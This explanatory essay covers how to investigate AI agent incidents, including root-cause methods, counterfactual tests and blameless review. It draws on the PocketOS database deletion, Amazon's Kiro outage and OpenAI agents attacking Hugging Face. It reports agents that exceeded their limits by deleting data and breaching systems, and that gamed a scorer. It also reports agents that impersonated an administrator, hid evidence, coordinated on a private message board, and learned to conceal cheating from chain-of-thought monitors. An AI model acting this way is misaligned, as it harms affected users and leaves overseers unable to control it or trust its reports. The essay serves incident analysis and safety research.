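People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

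The wording of a question can also change what people remember. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash in which no broken glass appeared. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with "hit" instead. A week later, 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed into" remembered broken glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

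Investigators interview people because witnesses can supply facts that appear in no record, such as where they found a key or what a colleague told them. An agent questioned after an incident can rarely do this. Most of what it can correctly report is already in the text it is reading, so an investigator with the full transcript can usually look it up.

Investigators can test an agent's account in a way they can't test a human witness's, by saving the conversation and putting different questions to identical copies of it. They disconnect the agent's tools first so that it can't do more damage. They might ask 50 copies "What happened before the deletion?" and another 50 "Why did you ignore the freeze?" If only the second group mentions panic, the question probably prompted it. If both groups mention it, that still doesn't prove the account is true, because copies of one model can all make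 the same mistake.

### Turning statements into leads

An agent's statement is most useful when investigators can use it to decide where to look. If the agent says a query came back empty, they can check the database log, and if it names a file as the source of a password, they can open the file. If it says data is gone for good, they should ask the provider and look for copies before believing it. Where possible, they should check the agent's claims against records it couldn't have altered, since some agents in the July incident falsified tool results.

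An agent's claim about why it acted should be tested by experiment. In the furniture shop's log, the agent reasoned that "the order arrived damaged" before refunding £480 for a £48 lamp. The shop can run the agent on the original email 100 times, then another 100 times with the sentence "The desk is fine" added. If the wrong refunds nearly disappear, the agent's reasoning pointed to a real weakness in how it reads such emails. If they continue at the same rate, the shop should look for another explanation.

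A postmortem can quote the agent, but it should include the question that prompted the answer and say whether the agent wrote it before or after the act. If an agent that deleted a database later wrote that it had panicked, the postmortem can report that statement, but it needs other evidence to conclude that panic caused the deletion.

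## What counts as the cause

After investigators establish what an agent did, they still have to explain why the harm happened, and their explanation determines what people change afterwards. PocketOS's loss of its database, for example, could be due both to a model's wrong guess, which calls for a better model, and to a token for managing web domains that could also delete storage, which calls for a different token.

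### Root causes and contributing factors

A root cause is the most basic condition behind an incident. Removing it would have prevented the incident and would prevent others like it. A common way to find it is to keep asking why. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, gave the example of a machine that stopped when an overload blew a fuse. The overload came from a bearing that was short of oil because the oil pump had a worn shaft. The shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scrap. Replacing the fuse would have restarted the machine for a while, but fitting a strainer removed the problem.

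This method works only if each answer leads to something that someone can change. In the PocketOS case, an investigator might answer that the rental firms had no bookings because the database was gone, that the database was gone because an agent deleted it, and that the agent deleted it because the model made a mistake. The questions would stop there, because nobody can read the reason for the mistake in the model's weights. The answer "the model made a mistake" gives Crane, Cursor and Railway nothing they could change. Even Anthropic would need to know what kind of mistake it was, and when the model tends to make it, before it could train the model to avoid it.

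Those questions also followed only one line of explanation. An investigator could have asked why the token allowed the deletion, or why Railway's server carried it out at once. The second question leads to a condition that Railway changed within days.

In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in complex systems, argued against looking for a single root cause. Such systems have many defences, so a serious accident usually needs several faults at once, each necessary but not sufficient alone. He thought that naming one root cause satisfies a social need to blame something specific and reflects little understanding of how systems fail. On his view, a postmortem should list contributing factors, the conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful.

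Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). People, companies and programs each control part of a system, and each acts on a model of how the rest works. An accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended, because those models are wrong or incompatible.

In the PocketOS incident, Crane thought the token could only manage domains, and the agent apparently treated the volume as part of staging. Railway had designed its interface for deployment scripts. Abdelwahab describes the arrangement as a contract in which a user authenticates and sends a command, and the command runs. Railway's server followed that contract when it deleted the volume, so an investigator looking for a broken part would have found nothing wrong with the server.

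A list of contributing factors has drawbacks too. It can grow without limit, and a company with a serious fault can point to the minor faults of others to avoid blame. Some incidents also have one cause that matters far more than the rest. If a bug makes a harness send a payment twice, for example, the company should fix the bug.

### The but-for test

The usual way to test a suspected cause is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. If not, the suspected cause is a "but-for" cause. Courts use a version of this test, with further rules for deciding who is liable.

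The test identifies too many causes if taken literally. For example, PocketOS would not have lost its database if Crane had never founded the company. Investigators therefore focus on conditions that someone could reasonably have changed. They also have to specify what would have replaced the condition, because "without the model" could mean using a different model, having a person do the work, or leaving the work until Monday.

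The test can also miss causes when several things could each have produced the same harm. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent founded the main message board, but METR found that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. If the founder had never run, the other agents might well have gathered on that earlier board. Hundreds of agents then joined the attack, so removing any one of them would probably have made little difference. The test is more useful for conditions the agents shared, such as their access to the same Artifactory server.

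For agents, the answer is often a probability. Suppose a coding agent has a credential problem in 1 task in 50 and looks for another credential in 1 in 20 of those cases. Half the time it finds one that can delete data, and 1 time in 10 it then deletes the wrong thing. With these invented figures, the chance of a wrongful deletion is:

1/50 × 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1 in 20,000 tasks

Halving any of the four figures halves the risk, so none is more the root cause than the others. But some are easier to reduce. Better training might lower the last figure to 1 in 100, which would still leave some risk. Removing every credential that can delete data would reduce the third to zero.

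### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues offer a way to look for causes beyond the model's mistake. They draw on a method from aviation that traces an accident from a pilot's unsafe act back to working conditions, supervision and the organisation. Their version for AI agents has three types of factor:

- System factors are features that stay the same wherever people use the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the built-in instructions and the harness code.
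- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could get.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two types.

At PocketOS, the system factors include whatever in the model's training made it inclined to act without asking, Cursor's built-in instructions, and a harness that let the request through. The contextual factors include the credential mismatch, the token in an unrelated file, the token's excessive permissions, and Railway's immediate deletion. Ezell and colleagues also tell investigators to check whether an agent could see enough of what its tools were doing. The part of the volume identifier that Crane published is a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether the volume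 belongs to staging or production.

The agent seems to have made two cognitive errors. It mistook a production volume for a staging one, and it deleted the volume when it could have asked Crane. The main evidence for the first error is the agent's own explanation, which fits the task but is weak evidence of what the agent had assumed.

The three types are useful because different parties can act on them. Anthropic controls the training, Cursor controls the harness, and PocketOS and Railway control most of the context. None of them can correct a cognitive error directly, so they have to change something else to make such errors less likely or less harmful.

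The framework is better at explaining why an agent acted than why the damage was so great. PocketOS had no recent backup that it could restore on its own. The lack of one didn't influence the agent, so it fits none of the three types well, but it left the rental firms without their bookings on Saturday.

### Testing each factor at PocketOS

Railway eventually recovered the data, so the loss to explain is the deletion and the disruption that followed. The table shows the but-for test applied to six conditions.

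| Condition | Would removing it have prevented the loss? | Who could have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| The model deleted a volume without checking | Yes, if it had asked first | Anthropic, through training |
| The written rules did not stop the deletion | Perhaps, if clearer rules had worked | Cursor and PocketOS |
| The agent could read a stray token | Probably, unless it found another | PocketOS |
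| The token could delete volumes | Yes, unless it found a more powerful one | Railway, and perhaps PocketOS |
| Railway deleted the volume at once, without confirmation | Most of it, if PocketOS could have undone the deletion | Railway |
| PocketOS had no recent backup it could restore | Not the deletion, but much of the disruption | Railway and PocketOS |

The written rules are hard to assess. One rule that the agent later quoted to Crane forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. A careful employee would have understood that the same caution applied, but a rule that mentioned databases and cloud services might have worked better. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which did cover what the agent says it did. Crane concludes that enforcement has to come from the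 systems the agent uses.

Critics also blamed PocketOS for the stray token. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* questions Crane's decision to store it with his code. Keeping it elsewhere would probably have prevented this deletion, and PocketOS could have done that on its own. Crane had written in his original post that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and that Railway's token screen gave no warning.

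Railway's main defence is that Crane could have created a narrower token. Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed", but his own list of tokens makes this doubtful. Each token he describes is limited to an account, a workspace or a project, and users can narrow a project token to one environment. He doesn't describe any token limited to one kind of action. Crane needed to manage web domains, presumably for the live service, so a project token for the live environment might also have been able to delete the live volume. Abdelwahab also lists a login method with finer permissions, but it is meant for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

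A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent couldn't complete it. An agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person, so Crane wants approval through a separate channel, such as a text message. But an owner who saw only the identifier might have approved the deletion, thinking the volume belonged to staging. A delay is more reliable because nobody has to spot the mistake beforehand. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. With the 48-hour delay Railway now applies to all deletions, he would have had almost two days to undo it.

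Railway had further backup copies elsewhere, so the relevant condition is that PocketOS could not find and restore a recent one itself. Railway could have made its copies available to customers, and PocketOS could have kept one with another company.

Several conditions pass the test, so investigators have to decide which to fix first. The missing delay was a good choice because fixing it protects every Railway customer from mistakes by both people and agents, and nobody needs to know why the model acted as it did. Anthropic still has reason to work on the model's behaviour, since the next agent may act on a server with no delay.

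TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane similarly gave more weight to the surrounding systems than to the model's decision. The but-for test supports him, but by that test his own company's stray token was also a cause, and he presents the token mainly as Railway's failure.

### Automated failure attribution

In a long transcript, it can take a person hours to find where a run went wrong. In automated failure attribution, a model reads the record of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define what it should look for in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*

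They call a run τ and its result Z(τ), which is 1 for failure and 0 for success. Suppose someone replaces agent i's action at step t with a correct one and lets the run continue from there, producing a new run, τ(i,t). The original action is a decisive error if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several actions meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive error under this method. Suppose the PocketOS agent decided to delete a volume, searched for a token, found one and sent the request. Correcting any of these steps could have saved the database, so the decisive error is the first one, the decision to delete a volume.

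Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts read the record of each run and marked the agent and step responsible for the failure. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Later methods improved on this. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025), a model infers what caused an error, proposes a correction and predicts how the run would have continued. The method found the right step in 47.5% of the runs from automatically designed systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built ones. Current models may well do better, but investigators should use these answers to decide where to start reading.

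Even a correctly identified step may not explain the failure. The experts did not rerun each system with a correction, so their labels are judgements about what would have happened. A rerun could also fail for a different reason, because agents vary from run to run. The formula gives each run a single result, but investigators would need to repeat the corrected run and compare failure rates, which can take hundreds or thousands of runs.

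In *DoVer* (2025), Ma and colleagues edited failed runs and let the agents continue. Their corrections turned 18% to 28% of failures into successes, and they found that different corrections could each repair the same run. Treating the earliest correctable step as the cause is a convention, and a later step may be easier to prevent.

The definition also covers only what agents did. The token's powers and the missing delay at Railway were not steps in the run, so the method could never identify them as causes. Investigators can use it to find which mistake the model made, but not what made the mistake possible or why it did so much damage.

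### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Some causes lie in how the company trained the model before the run. This is the main difficulty in explaining why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

There is good evidence that task difficulty played a part. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. But harder tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents using more reasoning were more likely to join the board. To separate the two effects, investigators would have to compare agents with the same reasoning budget on solvable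 and unsolvable tasks.

The messages seem to have had a strong influence too. METR found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. But many of these agents were already looking for ways to cheat, so the figure doesn't show how many would have attacked without the board.

The agents' false belief that a scorer would check their methods also mattered. OpenAI says many continued to attack Hugging Face days after obtaining the correct flag. If they had known there was no such check, they would probably have submitted the flag and stopped. Correcting their belief might have prevented the attack, but it would also have let them cheat successfully.

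OpenAI traced some of these habits to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a security flaw that let it copy the original, and the training process rewarded it for the result. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its tools couldn't do this. It took full control of its computer to change the time and was rewarded for that too.

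Such rewards make similar behaviour more likely later. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents had tried to probe restricted systems more often as training went on. They also shared data without permission more often. OpenAI believes this began with training in which agents were supposed to work together through an official tool, and that they then learned to improvise their own channels.

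Others see the attack as a sign of a more general misalignment, in which models break limits whenever doing so helps them complete a task. OODA Loop's *What Happened* relays a commentator's argument that models in training used a message board to share ways to hack and cheat, even though they weren't being tested on hacking. OpenAI's timeline supports this view. In May, an agent working on a spreadsheet tried to break through Artifactory to reach files it couldn't open. Another left a note asking other agents for a missing protein database file.

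The way OpenAI had set up those tasks also made them impossible, so they fit its explanation. But they make it harder to call the combination rare, as do the incidents at AISI and Anthropic, where other companies' models attacked real targets or tried to.

A third view puts more weight on governance, meaning how companies supervise their models and decide when to stop them. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, complains that AI developers respond to problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought". OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It says that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to the incident, and that it had not applied its usual safeguards to all internal tests.

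One of OpenAI's experiments supports the point about safeguards. A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and built-in instructions from OpenAI's commercial products. This is close to a but-for test, because OpenAI changed the conditions and measured the behaviour again. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't name the model. It also changed the harness and instructions together, so it's unclear which one made the difference.

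These explanations are compatible. Training could have made the agents more willing to break limits, impossible tasks could have given them a reason, and the company's decisions could have left them free to continue. The disagreement still matters because each explanation suggests a different fix. If impossible tasks were the main cause, removing them should prevent most such attacks. If the models are more generally misaligned, they will also break limits on tasks they could have solved properly.

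### Evidence that could settle the dispute

| Suspected cause | How to test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Run the same model on solvable tasks under the same conditions | It breaks out about as often |
| Rewards for cheating | Retrain a copy without those rewards | The copy cheats about as often |
| Training to collaborate | Retrain a copy without the collaboration tool | The copy still builds message boards |
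| Poor supervision | Examine who saw the warnings and what they could have stopped | Nobody could have acted on them in time |

Researchers can apply the but-for test to the model itself by retraining it. They would train two copies of the same early version, leaving a suspected cause out of one copy's training and keeping everything else as similar as possible. They would then run both on the same tasks many times and compare how often each one broke the rules. Because training also involves chance, they should ideally train several copies each way.

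This would be very expensive for a large model. A smaller model would cost less, but it might lack the skill to escape a sandbox, so a low rate of escapes would be weak evidence about its inclinations.

An easier test would use versions saved at different points in training. OpenAI found that rule-breaking increased during training, but models also become more capable as they train, so the later versions may have been more willing to break limits or just better at it. Researchers could give every saved version a way to cheat that needs little skill. If later versions still cheated more often, that would suggest that they were more willing to break limits. OpenAI has kept versions of the research model and related models in restricted storage, so it may be able to run this test.

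Comparing the two models in the attack could also help. OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board and found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't show which model was more prone to join, because METR's report doesn't give the number of agents OpenAI had launched on each. Investigators could compare the rates if they had those totals and the two groups of agents had similar tasks and time limits.

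In August, OpenAI said it was running smaller training experiments to assess its models' behaviour while its largest planned training run remained on hold. It hasn't said whether the experiments include retraining a model without one of the suspected causes.

METR says its outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says the period officially began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later, after the relevant training.

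At OpenAI's request, METR also examined whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour and concluded that it had. This gives outside support to the explanation based on impossible tasks. But the account of what happened in training comes only from OpenAI, and its published graphs of rule-breaking cover only part of one of the training runs behind the research model.

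## Blameless review and independent investigation

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents misusing the company's package store and let the run continue. A log can show when they made that decision but not why. The staff could explain their reasoning, but a frank answer might damage their careers, and OpenAI would decide how much of it the public heard. Investigators therefore need employees to speak openly, as well as access to records the company may prefer to keep private.

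### The case for blameless review

A blameless review is a postmortem that looks for conditions to change and does not punish people for honest mistakes. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, made the case for it in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). He described a cycle in which managers punish an engineer for an outage and other engineers learn to withhold details. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, which makes the next outage more likely. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book on running large computer services, tells reviewers to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.

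These ideas came to software from aviation and medicine. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, in *Just Culture* (2007), looked at how an organisation can encourage people to report mistakes and still hold them to account. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The people closest to an incident know things about it that no record contains.
2. If they expect punishment, they will keep some of this to themselves.
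3. Most harmful errors come from conditions that would lead other competent people into the same error.
4. A company that doesn't punish honest error will therefore learn more about its incidents and prevent more of them.

Some evidence suggests that fear of punishment stops people from reporting their mistakes. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment when they reported their own mistakes, and kept the reports confidential. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so part of the increase may have come from fear of being punished for staying silent.

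The claim about conditions is harder to test, because a reviewer who looks for contributing conditions will nearly always find some. The claim is most convincing when several people have made the same mistake in the same place.

### Whether the argument applies to an agent

The argument for leniency mostly fails for the agent itself. An agent has no career to protect, and questioning it after an incident rarely adds facts that aren't in the transcript, so leniency would reveal little.

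However, training can have a similar effect to fear. If a training process lowers a model's score only when a grader notices cheating, it rewards well-hidden cheating as much as honest work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a second model found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing about it.

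OpenAI's more recent models have also hidden things. Fried and Sabin report that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source. In the Hugging Face case, agents that had seen a computed flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. METR reports that these agents looked for ways to erase the evidence and sometimes warned new agents not to look at the flag.

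Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes these agents as hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. METR's findings suggest they were hiding it mainly from the automated scorer. The scorer wasn't running the check they feared, but expecting a penalty was enough to make them hide what they did.

Developers should keep the reward for a task separate from the reward for reporting on it. In OpenAI's experiment with trained confessions, for example, admitting a fault did not lower the model's score for its original answer. This is close to a blameless review for a model. A company can still withdraw the agent or restrict its permissions without losing its testimony, provided the company has saved the transcript.

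The argument for blameless review applies in full to the people around the agent. Only Crane could say what he had believed his token could do, and only the furniture shop's supervisor knows whether "refund for broken lamp" looked like a £48 payment or whether nobody expected supervisors to check amounts. These details suggest what to change, and an interviewee can easily leave them out.

People at OpenAI now have reasons to be careful beyond their employer's reaction. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour. An advocacy group has also sued the company over the break-in, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI employees who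 are overruled on disclosing an incident can take the matter to senior leadership. That helps if a middle manager is in the way, but much less if the incident raises questions about the leaders' own decisions.

### Blaming the agent or the nearest person

Calling an agent "rogue" blames the agent and leaves people's decisions unexamined. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines but obscures important issues. People at OpenAI decided to switch off some safeguards, to let the run continue on 27 June and to restart the hacking tests on 7 July. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that they also gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than customers can get. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the specific prompt the company gave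 the agents.

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that the company had lacked sufficient controls and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. Both explanations can be true, but OpenAI could have fixed the controls without waiting to understand the models.

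Investigators still have to describe what agents did. Moody's own article quotes a report that agents on the German-language wiki created a user account resembling the administrator's, replacing a letter in the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Investigators can fairly write that the agents "impersonated the administrator" without deciding who should be held responsible.

The opposite mistake is to blame whichever person was closest. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who barely controlled an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

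One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many people blamed the operators, who had relied on this misleading display. The furniture shop's supervisor was in a similar position, because the approval screen didn't show the amount. If a company adds a human approval step without giving the approver enough information, the step adds little safety and exposes the approver to blame when something goes wrong.

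### The Kiro dispute

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that an AI agent had been involved in an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In December 2025, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. A tool that customers use to examine their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours in one region of mainland China.

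In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because an agent can choose a destructive repair and also have permissions it should never have had. Both would be causes under the but-for test. The dispute is mostly about which cause to name, and Amazon has an interest in the answer because it sells Kiro to other companies.

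"User error" is also an odd phrase here, because Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer, set the access rules and ran the system that went down. Blaming the user therefore moves responsibility from Amazon's product to its employee, rather than from one company to another as it would at PocketOS.

Amazon's remedy is better evidence of the cause than the label it gave the incident. The company introduced mandatory peer review for every engineer's access to live systems, which it would have had little reason to do if one person's carelessness had been the whole problem. Without the transcript, outsiders can't judge whether deleting the environment was a sensible choice given what the agent had read.

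### The substitution test

Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the outage resembles the substitution test, which is standard in safety work. Investigators ask whether another person with similar training and experience, in the same situation and with the same information, would probably have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual will do little to prevent it from happening again. James Reason credits the test to Neil Johnston in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), though people often associate it with Dekker.

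When applied to people, the test is usually a thought experiment, and reviewers who know the outcome tend to overestimate what they would have noticed. The furniture shop could get a more reliable answer by showing ten other supervisors the £480 refund on its old approval screen, among 50 routine requests, and counting how many approve it.

With an agent, investigators can run the test properly. They restore a copy of the systems to the point just before the harmful act, put another model in the same harness, and repeat the run many times. Suppose the original model deletes a volume in 12 of 200 runs, or 6%. If a second model deletes it in 10 of 200, the situation probably makes the mistake more likely. If the second model never deletes it, its true rate is probably below 1.5%, and the first model has a problem of its own.

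| | Other models do the same about as often | Other models rarely do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Other operators would have set it up the same way** | Change the task, tools or permissions | Change the model, and warn others who use it |
| **Other operators would have set it up differently** | Find out why this operator didn't | Work on both the model and the setup |

In the bottom row, investigators still shouldn't rush to punish anyone. An operator may have set up the agent badly because the instructions were poor or nobody else was on shift.

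Amazon's claim is true of the permissions, since any tool with that access could have deleted the environment. But an ordinary script would have done so only if someone had written that instruction, and a human engineer might have looked for a smaller repair. Amazon could test this by giving copies of the original fault to Kiro, another agent and several engineers, and counting how many chose deletion. It reported no such comparison in its rebuttal.

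The Hugging Face incident is a rough version of the test, because agents on two different models joined the attack. That is evidence against the idea that one bad model was responsible, though both models came from OpenAI. Outsiders can't compare the two models' rates, because the total number of agents is unclear. METR's report puts it in the tens of thousands, but Liu reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators it was about 10,000. If 1,200 agents used the message board, that would be 12% of 10,000 but 4% of 30,000.

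A practice can be unsafe even if the test shows that everyone would have done the same. If most engineers give agents full access, none of them is blamed under the test, and the dangerous habit continues. Models trained on similar data in similar ways may also share a fault, which several developers would then need to fix.

### Accountability without punishing staff

People still have to answer for the harm when employees are spared punishment. Under Allspaw's approach, engineers who contributed to an outage owe their colleagues a full account of it and help in preventing the next one. In his later work, Dekker describes a restorative approach that asks who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. After the PocketOS deletion, the rental firms needed their bookings back, an explanation and some assurance that it wouldn't happen again, but not the name of whoever designed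 Railway's older entry point.

A company can give outsiders a detailed account that identifies people by role instead of name. It might say that a responder recognised the agents' traffic and advised against stopping the run, and explain why. The responder's reason is the most useful part because it shows whether to change the training, the alert or the responder's authority, but it is also the part a frightened employee is most likely to leave out. The account should also cover which data and systems the incident affected, what the company has changed, and how it has tested the change.

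This protection covers honest error but not destroying records or lying to investigators. Some cases in between will be disputed, and Dekker argues that who decides them matters a great deal. A manager who approved an agent's excessive permissions should not judge whether the engineer who used them was reckless.

Identifying people only by role also does little to protect senior executives, since everyone knows who the chief executive is. There is less reason to protect them, because the argument for leniency is that people make errors under conditions they didn't choose, and executives choose many of those conditions.

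The same reasoning applies to the company as a whole. Companies withhold information if they expect it to hurt them, so there's a case for treating voluntary disclosure leniently. But a company sets its own staffing, safeguards and deadlines, and a court or regulator can force it to hand over documents. It can therefore pay for the damage and publish its failures while promising its responders that they won't lose their jobs for answering honestly in an interview. That promise doesn't settle whether an opponent can use a postmortem as evidence in court.

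### The terms of METR's inquiry

When the developer holds most of the evidence, outsiders can investigate only on terms it accepts, unless the law requires otherwise. METR and OpenAI agreed on their terms on 29 July 2026. The first visit lasted two days. After the three investigators pointed out gaps in OpenAI's data, the company invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August.

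OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry could cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and how was OpenAI using them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

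Six of these resemble questions that METR had published as a template for such inquiries, and OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. The parties excluded everything else, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, although METR was free to describe the inquiry's scope and terms. The two tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. METR states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made some corrections and changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR took no payment but accepted free computing to analyse the transcripts.

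### Objections and the investigators' defence

Critics called the inquiry too small and too narrow, and some argued that it was not independent because OpenAI could edit the report and METR's access to future incidents depends on the company's goodwill. More mildly, the law researchers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena wrote in an article quoted by Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, outsiders had examined the incident only "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent."

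METR concedes that two concerns affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. Its work relies on good relationships with companies, and it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. It still stands by its substantive conclusions, and it thanks OpenAI for sharing more data than the company had first planned.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She says this lets rival companies learn from the findings, brings in scientists with different incentives, and lets readers judge the investigators. She thinks a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the incident about as well as she can, though she acknowledges that METR didn't publish its prompts or code. That seems to overestimate what readers can do,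 since OpenAI let METR publish so little of the agents' raw reasoning.

The report includes many findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as the extent of the agents' coordination and their attempts to fake records, which is good evidence that it isn't a whitewash. The choice of questions seems a more serious weakness than the redactions. Almost all the questions concern the agents, and none covers why people missed the warnings or restarted the tests. METR was well qualified to study the agents, and its own template had a similar focus. But as a result, the public account of OpenAI's decisions came mainly from OpenAI rather than from the independent inquiry.

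Redaction can do more damage when the disputed evidence is commercially valuable. Anthropic removed confidential details from METR's study, published in November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up research at the company. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), replying for Anthropic in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused to provide the unredacted version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." A developer could give the same answer after an incident, although this study did not concern one.

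### Proposals for a public investigator

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI companies shouldn't be allowed to assess themselves. They write that if OpenAI or Anthropic had stayed silent, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents. That second claim fits Anthropic's cases better than the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim itself detected and announced.

A US Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley took up the question at a hearing on 30 September 2026. Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. According to Liu, Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers don't know how many incidents occur, because companies may never report many of them. Painter (2026) stressed in his written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have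 observed. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter called for more public disclosure of incidents and of what the most advanced models can do.

A company that discloses an incident still chooses what to investigate. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, they would require a clear trigger for opening an investigation, limit it to the incident and keep some information confidential. They model the body on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, determines their probable causes and issues safety recommendations (NTSB, *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, 2025).

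| | METR's inquiry at OpenAI | An NTSB air accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | OpenAI invited the investigators | Congress requires one for every civil aviation accident |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | The board decides |
| Records and witnesses | OpenAI chose what to provide | The board can issue subpoenas |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The board publishes, within legal limits on confidential material |

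A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why this independence is valuable. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB found that the driver had failed to watch the road, but it also identified Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

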